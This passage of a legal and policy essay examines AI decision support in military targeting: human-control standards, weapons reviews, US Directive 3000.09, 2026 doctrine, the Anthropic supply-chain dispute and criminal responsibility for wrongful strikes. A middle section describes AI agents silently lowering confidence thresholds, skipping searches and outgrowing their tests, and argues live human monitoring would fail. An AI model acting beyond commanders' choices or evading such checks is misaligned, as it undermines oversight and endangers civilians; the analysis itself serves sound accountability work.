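| Horowitz and Scharre | Conscious decision, trained user | Enough information to judge lawfulness | A recent image, or an analyst's documented check |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Nothing for certain | Tracking, and probably tracing | A check for changed use, and a commander who knows the error rate and accepts responsibility |
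| Ekelhof | A final human step | Human work in the earlier steps | Vetting before the list reaches the officer |
| Hepworth and colleagues | A human keeps formal authority | Stated limits on what the software may nominate | Fixed orders on evidence and its age |
| US standard, if it applies | The officer can reject the target | Unclear, as no level is fixed | A design that shows the evidence |
| ICRC | A person formally decides | Human judgement on the legal question | Time and information to reach that judgement |

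Few of these repairs lengthen the final approval. A two-minute approval could meet most of the accounts' requirements if an analyst had spent an hour on recent images that morning and the officer could open the dated result. A half-hour approval based on the same two-line summary would meet almost none of them. Decision support can therefore meet the standard, but only as part of a process in which someone examines the evidence.

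### Too vague, or already the law?

Horowitz and Scharre warn that an undefined phrase could become a platitude that appears to settle questions it leaves open. One reply, in UNIDIR's paper, is that treaties already use terms they do not define, such as "unnecessary suffering". Article 36 adds that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states specified what human control must include.

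These replies show that a vague term can be law, but they don't show that "meaningful human control" would constrain anybody. The proportionality rule also depends on a vague word, "excessive", but it requires the commander to compare expected civilian harm with the anticipated military advantage, whereas "meaningful" doesn't specify any comparison. A rule that listed minimum conditions, such as access to the sources and the power to stop an attack, would avoid most of this objection, because an investigator could prove that a force had broken it.

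Other critics think a control rule is unnecessary. In 2013 the British government said that existing IHL was sufficient to regulate autonomous weapons. One argument for this is that IHL regulates results, so if an attack hits a lawful target and spares civilians, it doesn't matter who or what controlled the weapon. But IHL also imposes a duty to verify targets, which applies whatever the result of the attack.

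*What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway*, published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues more convincingly that commanders already need the information Article 36 demands, so demanding it again adds nothing. This is largely right for decision support, because the duty to verify already applies to the house.

Article 36 still sees a gap in IHL, which requires these legal judgements for each "attack" but only loosely defines what counts as one. If a force treated all 40 targets on the list as one attack and an officer approved them with one click, it could say that a human had judged the attack. A rule requiring human control over individual attacks would make that claim harder to defend. The rule could also govern the design of the screen, long before anyone plans a strike.

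### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

Strict human control could cause more deaths. Suppose a human team wrongly identifies 50 of every 1,000 targets and software wrongly identifies 20. Requiring people to identify the targets would then lead to 30 more wrongful attacks per 1,000 targets.

This objection is serious when people would replace a better machine, but much less so when they would only have a veto over it. If reviewers who can see the sources catch half of the software's 20 errors, 10 remain. Reviewers who can only reject targets cannot add a wrong one, unless the force replaces the rejected targets with weaker candidates. They can still cause delay and reject lawful targets, which may also lead to deaths if a rocket crew is about to fire. In missile defence, people therefore exercise control mainly by deciding when to switch the system on and monitoring it in case they need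 to switch it off. Software that did better than people in tests may also lose that advantage in a new city.

### A veto over what the machine has chosen

An officer with a veto can judge only the information shown on the screen. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, compares the approving officer to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was in the area and that the suspect owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor freely decides to bring charges, but the main reason for the wrongful charge is the police officer's omission.

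Human analysts also choose what commanders see, so the comparison does not by itself count against machines. But a prosecutor can question the police officer and demand the whole file, and the police officer may face punishment for hiding the alibi. With software, the nearest equivalent is for the military officer to open the sources and run further searches. An officer who does this and rejects three targets out of ten is part of the reason the force attacked the other seven. The officer with the two-line summary can reject the house as a target, but has no way of finding evidence against the strike that the summary left out.

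### When AI agents decide what to look for

Davidovic is mainly concerned with AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as databases and sensors, keep a memory of earlier steps, and repeat a cycle of planning, acting and checking until their own checks indicate that the task is complete. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for agents in battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Davidovic thinks it is unclear how far armed forces have got in adopting them. Her main example is Lattice, a command platform made by the defence company Anduril, but she knows of no public evidence that it is built around such an agent.

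In older fusion software, engineers decide in advance which sources to combine and at what score the software must refer a decision to a human. An agent can make these choices as it works. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander asks which of several trucks may be carrying a hostage. The agent might detect a little blue, matching the hostage's clothing, in footage from three cameras and give a probable answer with its reasoning. In another, the agent has a record that tree shade altered the colour of a similar vehicle last time, so it proceeds with a lower confidence level or sends a different sensor. If it lowers the level, no engineer or commander has chosen the new one.

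Davidovic traces the shift to four features: initiative, interpretation, the ability to break a goal into smaller ones, and changing memory. Even where engineers have written explicit rules for consulting a human, the language model still interprets those rules in each situation. The agent also acts on its own interpretation of a commander's order. An agent told to maintain air superiority over a sector might set itself surveillance and interception tasks, then reorder them when a new radar track appears.

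Suppose an agent, ordered to find command posts in the district, produced the entry for the house. It made 400 queries, found two suspicious intercepts and a picture of armed men at the door, and stopped without searching the register of displaced families. A fixed program with the same fault would miss the register every time, so engineers could find and correct it. But an agent might search the register for one house and not for the next, depending on its memory and how it interpreted the order. The officer can't tell from the summary what the agent left out, and checking 400 queries at 30 seconds each would take more than three hours.

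Agents could improve tracking while making tracing harder. An agent can notice that a record is old and request a new image, which fixed software may be unable to do. But engineers cannot predict the agent's choices in detail, and no officer has followed them. Testing is also less informative, because an agent with a month of accumulated memories may behave differently than it did when it passed the test.

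Davidovic proposes that any standard of human judgement must, at a minimum, require a person's judgement to be a key part of what explains and justifies the outcome. Data fusion often explains why a force strikes one target rather than another, so she concludes that armed forces cannot justifiably let AI agents do it in lethal operations under current or foreseeable conditions. She rejects the reply that human judgement during development and testing is enough, because an agent's changing goals and memory take the outcome too far from anything the developers intended. She thinks live supervision would also fail, because the volume of decisions would require a second AI system to watch the first. The human would then be judging whether the supervision works, not whether a target is lawful.

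Her argument is convincing for an officer who receives only the agent's selection, but it does not rule out every use of agents in data fusion. An analyst could let an agent gather material and then personally establish the status of the house from the original images and reports. That would lose some of the speed that makes agents attractive, but the analyst's judgement would again explain why the force attacked.

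Davidovic herself considers a ban unrealistic. She wants governments to stop relying on human approval where it cannot be effective, to test people and agents together, and to build in controls that do not depend on a language model's interpretation. For the house, such a control could be a fixed program that retrieves the latest image, the no-strike list and any record of residents before a target reaches the officer. The agent could add evidence but not skip a search. The program would also show which searches found nothing, so the officer would see that nobody had a current image of the house.

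## Weapons reviews, testing and United States policy

Fixed controls like these help only if someone has confirmed they work before a force starts using the software. International law has a procedure for examining new weapons in advance, and the United States has its own policy for weapons with autonomous functions. Governments wrote both mainly for weapons that fire or explode, and it is unclear how far either covers software that only proposes targets.

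### What Article 36 requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to carry out a legal examination, called a weapons review, of any new weapon, means or method of warfare before their forces use it. The state must determine whether using it would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state starts to study or develop the weapon, and it also applies to weapons bought from abroad.

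Reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons. They also ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can aim it at a specific military objective and limit its effects. They judge the weapon by its normal, expected use, because soldiers can use any weapon unlawfully.

Article 36 lets each state choose how to review its weapons. It does not require particular tests, outside checks or publication, and only a small minority of states have confirmed that they have a standing procedure. The United States is not bound by the Protocol but has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974 as a matter of policy.

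### Whether targeting software needs a review

If a force buys the software that ranked the house third on a list of 40 targets, the main argument against a weapons review is that the software can't hurt anyone by itself. Armies don't send maps, binoculars or filing systems for weapons reviews, though commanders use all of them to choose targets. Some of the traditional review questions, such as whether a weapon causes unnecessary suffering, make little sense for software that produces a list. The law already governs the attack itself, because the officer must verify the target whatever the list contains.

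The argument for a review relies on the word "method", which must cover something that "weapon" does not. A method of warfare is a way of conducting hostilities. A force that lets software pick hundreds of targets a day and gives an officer two minutes to approve each one has adopted a new way of deciding whom to attack. The review must also consider every rule that binds the state, including the duty to verify targets. If the screen never shows the sources behind a target, even a conscientious officer will struggle to comply, and it is too late to redesign the screen once the strikes have begun.

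The case for a review is much stronger for software that nominates or ranks particular targets than for software that translates documents or searches an archive. It is strongest if reviewers treat the software and the procedure for using it as one method. They could then approve ranking software for a headquarters where analysts examine the sources, and reject it for one where the officer sees only a summary. Article 36 doesn't settle whether a review is required, but a state that is unsure can still carry one out. A state that decides against a review must still take feasible precautions in every attack, which is hard to do with a tool it has never tested.

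### What a useful review would test

Test conditions have to resemble those in which the force will use the software, with the same sensors, weather and mix of military and civilian objects. The tests also need enough examples of the objects that matter most. If reviewers want to show that the software labels fewer than one school in 100 as military, a perfect result on 30 schools proves little, because software with an error rate of exactly 1 per cent would achieve it 74 per cent of the time. On 300 schools, it would do so only about 5 per cent of the time. The intended users should take part in the tests, at the pace expected in war, because people seem to follow wrong advice more often when they can't see the evidence behind it.

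A review should also list the conditions in which the software fails, with an instruction for each, because a pass certificate alone does not warn the operator about them. The experimental Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time after a change of sensor and viewing angle. A rule against using it at untested angles would have made it much less dangerous.

Retraining can invalidate an earlier test result, even if the software improves overall. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 objects, of which 50 are clinics. The old version labels 900 objects correctly and mislabels 2 of the clinics. The new version labels 930 correctly but mislabels 10 of the clinics.

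The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews calls for a new review when a state modifies a weapon in a way that alters its function. This is hard to apply to software that changes constantly. American contractors retrained Maven's models overnight during the Russian advance on Kyiv, and a full legal review of each version would have stopped the updates or become a formality. It would be better to test each update automatically on images that the developers have never seen. An update could go into use if it did no worse than the previous version on any type of protected site, and lawyers would review the software again whenever the force wanted to use it for a new purpose, area or type of target. AI agents would need the same test at regular intervals, because their memories can change their behaviour without any update.

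### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. It applies to autonomous weapon systems and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

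Both types must meet the directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Both must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and their controls must be easy for trained operators to understand. The directive also calls for data sources that the relevant staff can audit. Lawyers must review any plan to acquire or modify a weapon of either type.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding (making the weapon available for operations). The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

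Before development, the officials must confirm that the design allows for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The weapon must also stop or request instructions if it can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. Before fielding, they look for test evidence, a completed legal review and a system for monitoring changes in the weapon's data, surroundings and use.

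Some autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. The main exemption is for supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on the notification of such waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in a database of AI laws. The public learns little about how the process works in practice. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, asked about the process, declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon.

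An approved weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures take it outside the original approval. After smaller changes, testers must check that "critical safety features" have not degraded. The directive doesn't define that phrase, so it is unclear whether a drop from 48 clinics to 40 would count.

### Why software that recommends targets can fall outside

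The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The same image classifier could therefore receive very different scrutiny depending on whether the military connects it to a weapon system.

| Use of the same classifier (illustrative) | Likely category | Directive's testing rules | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone attacks any missile launcher it detects in an area | Autonomous weapon | Apply | Required twice |
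| A drone attacks a launcher after an operator selects it | Semi-autonomous weapon | Apply | Not required |
| A map program proposes launchers for any available aircraft to attack | Probably not a weapon system | Probably do not apply | Not required |

The map program might affect more strikes than either drone, but it has no weapon of its own, and the directive's semi-autonomous category covers weapon systems. One could argue that the program still belongs in that category, because the definition mentions pointing out potential targets to operators and prioritising selected ones. Even if the Pentagon accepted this argument, the program would have to meet the testing rules but would avoid the senior review, because a person selects each target. The directive requires the operator to keep control of that selection but does not specify how much the operator must know about the target.

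Directive 3000.09 allows for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, and it sets out how officials may approve them. It does not require a human operator in the loop. In a statement to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official overstated the directive's protection by citing it for the claim that forces have always kept a human operator in the loop when using autonomous capabilities.

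Other Pentagon guidance covers AI more broadly, but staff don't always follow it. A 2021 memo set out six "responsible AI" tenets, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The tools in these 10 projects perform tasks such as identifying targets, processing surveillance data and supporting tactical decisions.

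KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports the results that the GAO published on 14 October. Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten are too few to estimate a rate for all 300. Still, without a plan for monitoring, a project's team can't know when it needs a new review.

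Staff shortages make the gaps harder to close. The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would also cut funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

Systems classified as "not a weapon" can receive less scrutiny elsewhere too. In September, Hegseth told lawyers to complete reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that systems that are not weapons, such as passive sensors, will not face extensive review. That is reasonable for a microphone that detects the sound of propellers, but it would be harder to justify for software that proposes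 targets for attack.

A 2026 defence law could fill part of the gap. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the law requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, whether or not they are part of a weapon.

### Treating the whole chain as a weapon

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software "kill chain", which links detection to attack, as a weapon system in its own right. The think tank wants the Pentagon to update its definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system accordingly and to reflect the change in regulation, doctrine and training. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also argues for updating the current definitions rather than replacing them.

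CSIS's approach would direct attention to errors that build up from one program to the next. If a classifier, a fusion program and a ranking program each handle 95 per cent of cases correctly, and their errors are independent, all three will be right in only about 86 per cent of cases. Reviewers who tested each program separately would find it 95 per cent accurate, but nobody would have tested the combined output that the officer receives.

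Deciding where the chain ends and when it has changed is difficult. Central Command's version of Maven had 179 data sources in 2024. If each changed once a year, the chain would change about every two days. Senior officials also couldn't examine everything, since two reviews for each of 300 AI projects would mean 600. A narrower rule could cover only software that identifies, nominates or ranks specific targets.

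Even if the Pentagon called the chain a weapon system, the current directive would class it as semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review as long as a person approved each target. The Pentagon would also have to change the exemption, for example by requiring senior review when the software nominates more targets than the available staff can properly examine.

### The 2026 changes in doctrine and policy

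In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. Only the 2018 edition is public, but Bloomberg reviewed the new text for a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a future move from systems in which humans initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

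The difference between approving and monitoring matters most when staff run out of time. Suppose a cell has 340 targets and can examine only 200 in a day. If each strike needs approval, the other 140 wait, but if the system initiates strikes and people only monitor them, those 140 go ahead unless somebody intervenes. The published quotations don't show whether "actions" means strikes or only earlier steps, such as sending a drone to look. If it means strikes, the current directive would normally require senior review, except for the defensive systems it exempts.

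The same doctrine warns against relying exclusively on AI. It describes "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. It also has new material on reducing civilian harm, though it's unclear whether any of it draws on the strike at Minab. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The statement describes current practice, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future, but it gives no assurance that the practice will continue.

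On 5 June, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and requires AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It also requires the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that.

The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action. That definition would fit a system in which AI acts first and people monitor it. The memorandum calls for systems that respect the chain of command but omits the directive's phrase about appropriate human judgement. The Pentagon could keep that phrase in a new directive, but the memorandum does not require it to.

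The memorandum also ordered a policy within 90 days on governing AI in national security systems generally. This could matter more for decision support, because the policy could cover software such as Maven even if it isn't a weapon. The memorandum rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on the subject and its guidance, which had barred agencies from using AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike unless they had rigorously tested it and trained staff oversaw the estimates.

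Later in June, the Pentagon announced a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said the network would give commanders better information faster while "keeping human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". The announcement did not explain how a commander would check what an agent had left out.

There is no public sign that the Pentagon had issued the new directive by early December, three months after the deadline. It may have done so without an announcement, which is how it approved the April doctrine. Until a new version appears, the 2023 text is the best available guide to American policy, and nobody outside government can say how a new one would treat software that recommends targets.

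### The Senate's proposed rules

Congress may set its own rules. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill for the 2027 fiscal year that includes a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. Liang reports that the text largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. It also takes substantial parts from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, introduced in the Senate as the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026).

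The draft would keep the standard of appropriate human judgement but attach conditions to it. Human operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene or stop it, and take manual control, and must receive enough monitoring data to do so. The system must also keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. Another provision would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

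Those records would fill a gap, because the US military has reportedly said it has no way of knowing whether it used AI in specific air strikes. Investigators could use them to see which sources led to a target's nomination. The repository could also record when an officer caught an out-of-date target file, so that engineers could look for the same fault elsewhere. Much would depend on whether the final wording covers decision support as well as weapons.

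The draft would write the directive's existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could not abolish it by rewriting the directive. It would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the draft would forbid using AI or autonomous technology to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". That phrase is imprecise, but the duties to keep records and allow intervention are specific enough for an inspector to check. A separate section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the skills of its personnel, which could produce the evidence on targeting staff that is now missing.

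The House bill would require the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues in updating its directive, but leaves more of the decisions to the department.

Neither version is law. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from 17 November, reports that the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. An attempt to open debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July, when it received 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 opposed. By the time of the briefing, the Senate had still not taken up its bill, and committee staff from both chambers were negotiating a compromise.

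No agreed text appears to have been published by early December. If Congress doesn't finish before 3 January 2027, both bills expire and the work starts again under the Democratic majorities elected in November. Reed would then be in line to chair the Senate committee, so the framework would probably return.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

Without settled rules, the limits on military AI depend partly on contracts. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). On 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, but the two sides couldn't agree.

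On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he made the designation formal on 3 March. It went beyond ending a contract by also restricting other companies' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) describes the designation as meant to stop foreign adversaries from sabotaging national security systems.

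The government argues that the chain of command must decide how to use lawful force, and that a supplier's restrictions could hinder troops during an operation. NSPM-11 applies the same view to all suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can block the use of an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, though it allows temporary exceptions.

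Crowell & Moring, a law firm, interprets the memorandum in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. The memorandum's text is less explicit. Some usage limits might survive, because a contractual condition does not give a company the technical ability to switch a model off.

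Anthropic argues that the government retaliated against it for speaking publicly about AI policy. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports that the company also argues the designation exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, seventeen former national security officials who support the company told the court that Hegseth had announced his decision before completing the legally required review. They also fear that AI companies will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

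The government has a good point about accountability, since commanders, unlike companies, answer to elected officials. A model that refuses an order in the middle of an operation could also lead to deaths. But "lawful" excludes less than it may seem to, because no treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive the directive that contains the main American limits on them. The developer may also know better than the buyer where a model fails, which a weapons review needs to find out. A contract that required the developer to disclose the conditions in which the model fails, and left the decision to officials, would address both concerns, though it would not give Anthropic the guarantee it wanted.

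Anthropic's two conditions did not rule out decision support. Maven has reportedly used Claude to rank targets for people to approve, which does not make it a fully autonomous weapon. If the software initiated strikes while people only monitored them, the two sides would have to decide whether it was fully autonomous, and the contract dispute would depend on the same definitions as the directive.

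Each side has won in court, because the government made the designation under two different laws. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the court found the designation invalid under that law and unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found no bad motive on Anthropic's part but held that this second law doesn't require one. The dissenting judge thought the law did require a bad motive.

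The majority relied on Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court considered it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic in particular is a risk. The refusals are more specific evidence, although Anthropic later resolved them.

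In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The request was apparently still pending in early December, and the September ruling leaves the second designation in force.

### British policy

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website, lists three different policy standards among Australia's coalition partners. Britain's standard is worded like the American one but has a wider scope. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance, so the policy does not guarantee that a person approves each attack.

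The ethical principles in Britain's policy apply to AI across defence, including software that only informs a decision. One of them requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of the systems they use. An officer who saw only a two-line summary of a target might therefore not meet this requirement, even if the ministry did not consider the software a weapon. Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it by treaty. But the British term "context-appropriate" is no more precise than the American "appropriate". Britain also does not routinely publish its weapons reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether its broader policy leads to stricter testing.

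## Who is responsible for an unlawful strike

After an unlawful strike, investigators have to work out who is responsible. The law sets different tests for states, individuals, commanders and suppliers.

A hypothetical case shows how the tests differ. Targeting software recommends striking a building listed as an army barracks in a ten-year-old record. The army has since left and a developer has turned the building into flats, as satellite images in the attacking force's own archive show. The target file gives the record's date, but the officer on duty approves the strike without opening the file. The bomb kills 12 residents, though nobody involved wanted to kill civilians. The vendor states in its manual that the user is responsible for data quality.

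### The state

The United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* sets out the basic rule that a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. Lawyers widely accept that this set of articles reflects customary law.

The barracks strike is easy to attribute to the state. The armed forces are an organ of the state, so the officer's approval counts as the state's act, even if the officer ignored an order to read every file. A private company's conduct normally counts only if the state directs or controls it, or later adopts it as its own. But a claimant could leave the vendor out, because the armed forces kept the record, chose the software and carried out the strike.

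To prove a breach, the claimant could rely on the duty to verify targets. It would have to show that a feasible check existed and that the force did not make it. The archive images and the unopened file would probably be enough. The claimant would not have to prove that anyone meant harm, or identify the person most at fault. The general rules do not require fault, as the Stockholm institute SIPRI (2022) explains in a report on autonomous weapons, though the specific obligation a state has broken may require it.

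Showing that the state broke the rule of distinction would be harder, because lawyers disagree over whether the ban on making civilians the object of attack covers honest mistakes. In *The Iranian School Strike*, Rona (2026) applies the same reasoning to Minab. He doubts that the strike violated distinction if the attackers believed in good faith that the school was part of the base, but thinks it almost certainly violated the duty to take precautions. Human Rights Watch also concluded from the early reports that the strike was a violation and not a "blameless mistake".

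A responsible state owes full reparation and may also have to guarantee that it won't repeat the breach. *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* (Kumar, 2026) lists compensation and rehabilitation among the forms of reparation. The United States has usually made *ex gratia* payments, without admitting wrongdoing. In 1996, for example, it agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner. The settlement ended a case that Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, so the court never ruled whether the United States had broken the law.

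### The officer who approved the strike

A war crime is a serious violation of IHL that an individual commits with a guilty state of mind. Failing to take precautions is not in itself a war crime under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC). Rona, who helped draft the court's definitions of crimes, says the drafters left it out because they thought the standard was too vague for criminal punishment. A prosecutor in the barracks case would therefore have to prove the officer committed a different crime, such as attacking civilians.

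The physical side of that crime is fairly easy to prove. The Rome Statute requires only that the accused directed an attack against civilians, whether or not anyone died. Additional Protocol I also requires death or serious injury, which the prosecutor could show here. The case would depend on what the officer knew and intended.

| Standard | What the prosecutor must prove about the officer | Likely result in the barracks case |
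|---|---|---|
| Rome Statute, on the common reading | Meant to attack civilians, or knew that this would happen in the ordinary course of events | Acquittal, if the officer believed the building was a barracks |
| Customary law, as the Yugoslavia tribunal applied it | Intended to attack civilians, or knew of a serious risk of doing so and took it without justification | Conviction possible, if the officer knew the records were unreliable |
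| "Willfully", as the US military generally reads it | Acted deliberately and intended the result | Acquittal |
| Dereliction of duty under US military law | Had a duty to check, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it | Conviction likely, if orders required the check |

The first two rows reflect a dispute about recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk. In its Galić judgment, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that someone who recklessly attacks civilians acts "wilfully", and the ICRC's study of customary law reaches the same conclusion. More than 100 US-based international law experts wrote in April 2026 that the Minab strike could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. But the general rule in the Rome Statute, the ICC's treaty, mentions only intent and knowledge. According to SIPRI, many scholars conclude that this rule excludes recklessness, though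 some think it may cover a person who foresees civilian deaths and accepts them. The tribunal's cases are a good argument that custom includes recklessness, but they do not change the Rome Statute, so the same officer might be guilty in one court and not in another.

Carelessness alone is not criminal under either international standard. An officer who never considered that the record might be old was negligent but not reckless. This gives officers an incentive not to open the file, since they might learn the fact that would make the approval criminal. A recklessness standard partly removes that incentive, because an officer who has heard that many records are out of date and still approves targets without reading their files is knowingly taking a risk. The UN mission's finding that the conduct at Minab went beyond negligence depended on this kind of awareness.

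Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that gross failures to verify a target can also help to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. She adds that the failures at Minab were so plain that it would be hard to argue that the staff neither intended an unlawful attack nor accepted the risk of one. Her point about accepting the risk is much more persuasive than her point about intent, because a person who wrongly believes a building is a military base does not intend to attack civilians, however careless that belief is.

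Large numbers of approvals could help a prosecutor even under the stricter standard. Suppose the officer has learned that one record in ten describes a building where civilians now live, and then approves 50 unread files in a shift. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 records are right is about 0.5 per cent, so the officer can be practically certain that at least one is wrong. A prosecutor could argue that the officer knew civilians would come under attack in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the charge concerns a single strike, for which the risk was only 10 per cent. It isn't clear which argument an international court would accept.

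An officer could face other charges under national law. The Lawyers, Guns & Money blog post *Minab Revisited* (2026) suggests Article 92 of the US military code as a more realistic basis for individual accountability, because it requires proof of a neglected duty rather than of intent to hit a school. A conviction would establish that the officer broke a duty, but not that the deaths were a war crime.

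Rona argues that the US War Crimes Act goes further. It incorporates a 1907 rule that attackers must take "all necessary steps" to spare buildings dedicated to religion, art, science or charity, along with hospitals and historic monuments. He thinks a school could qualify. The argument is somewhat persuasive for Minab, but it would not apply to the barracks case because ordinary flats are not on the list.

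### The commander who knew or should have known

In an extended version of the barracks case, a general received a report a week before the strike that many target records were badly out of date. On the day of the strike, the general ordered the officer's unit to approve 200 targets by evening and did not mention the report.

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that the commander had effective control over the subordinate, and that the subordinate committed a crime because the commander failed to exercise that control properly. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander knew or should have known about the crime, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or report it for investigation.

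"Should have known" is a much lower standard than intent, and the report about old records would be strong evidence that it was met. SIPRI cites scholars who think commanders could be negligent if they know of a software update that would make a weapon more accurate but do not install it. The same reasoning would apply to a general who knows the software can warn users about old records but leaves the warning off.

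However, command responsibility requires a crime by a subordinate. If the officer was only negligent, the officer committed no war crime, and a charge of command responsibility against the general fails however much the general knew. Rona writes that commanders could face prosecution if they knew or should have known that their policies would lead to deadly violations of IHL. As a description of command responsibility, that is too broad, because not every violation of IHL is a crime.

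The prosecutor could instead charge the general directly. Under the Rome Statute, a person can be held responsible for committing a crime through someone else, even if that person is innocent. The charge requires proof of the general's own intent and knowledge. Under a recklessness standard, the case against the general would be stronger than the case against the officer, because the general had read the warning and then created the time pressure. This supports Rona's view that the people who set policy may be more exposed to prosecution than the person who "pushed the button".

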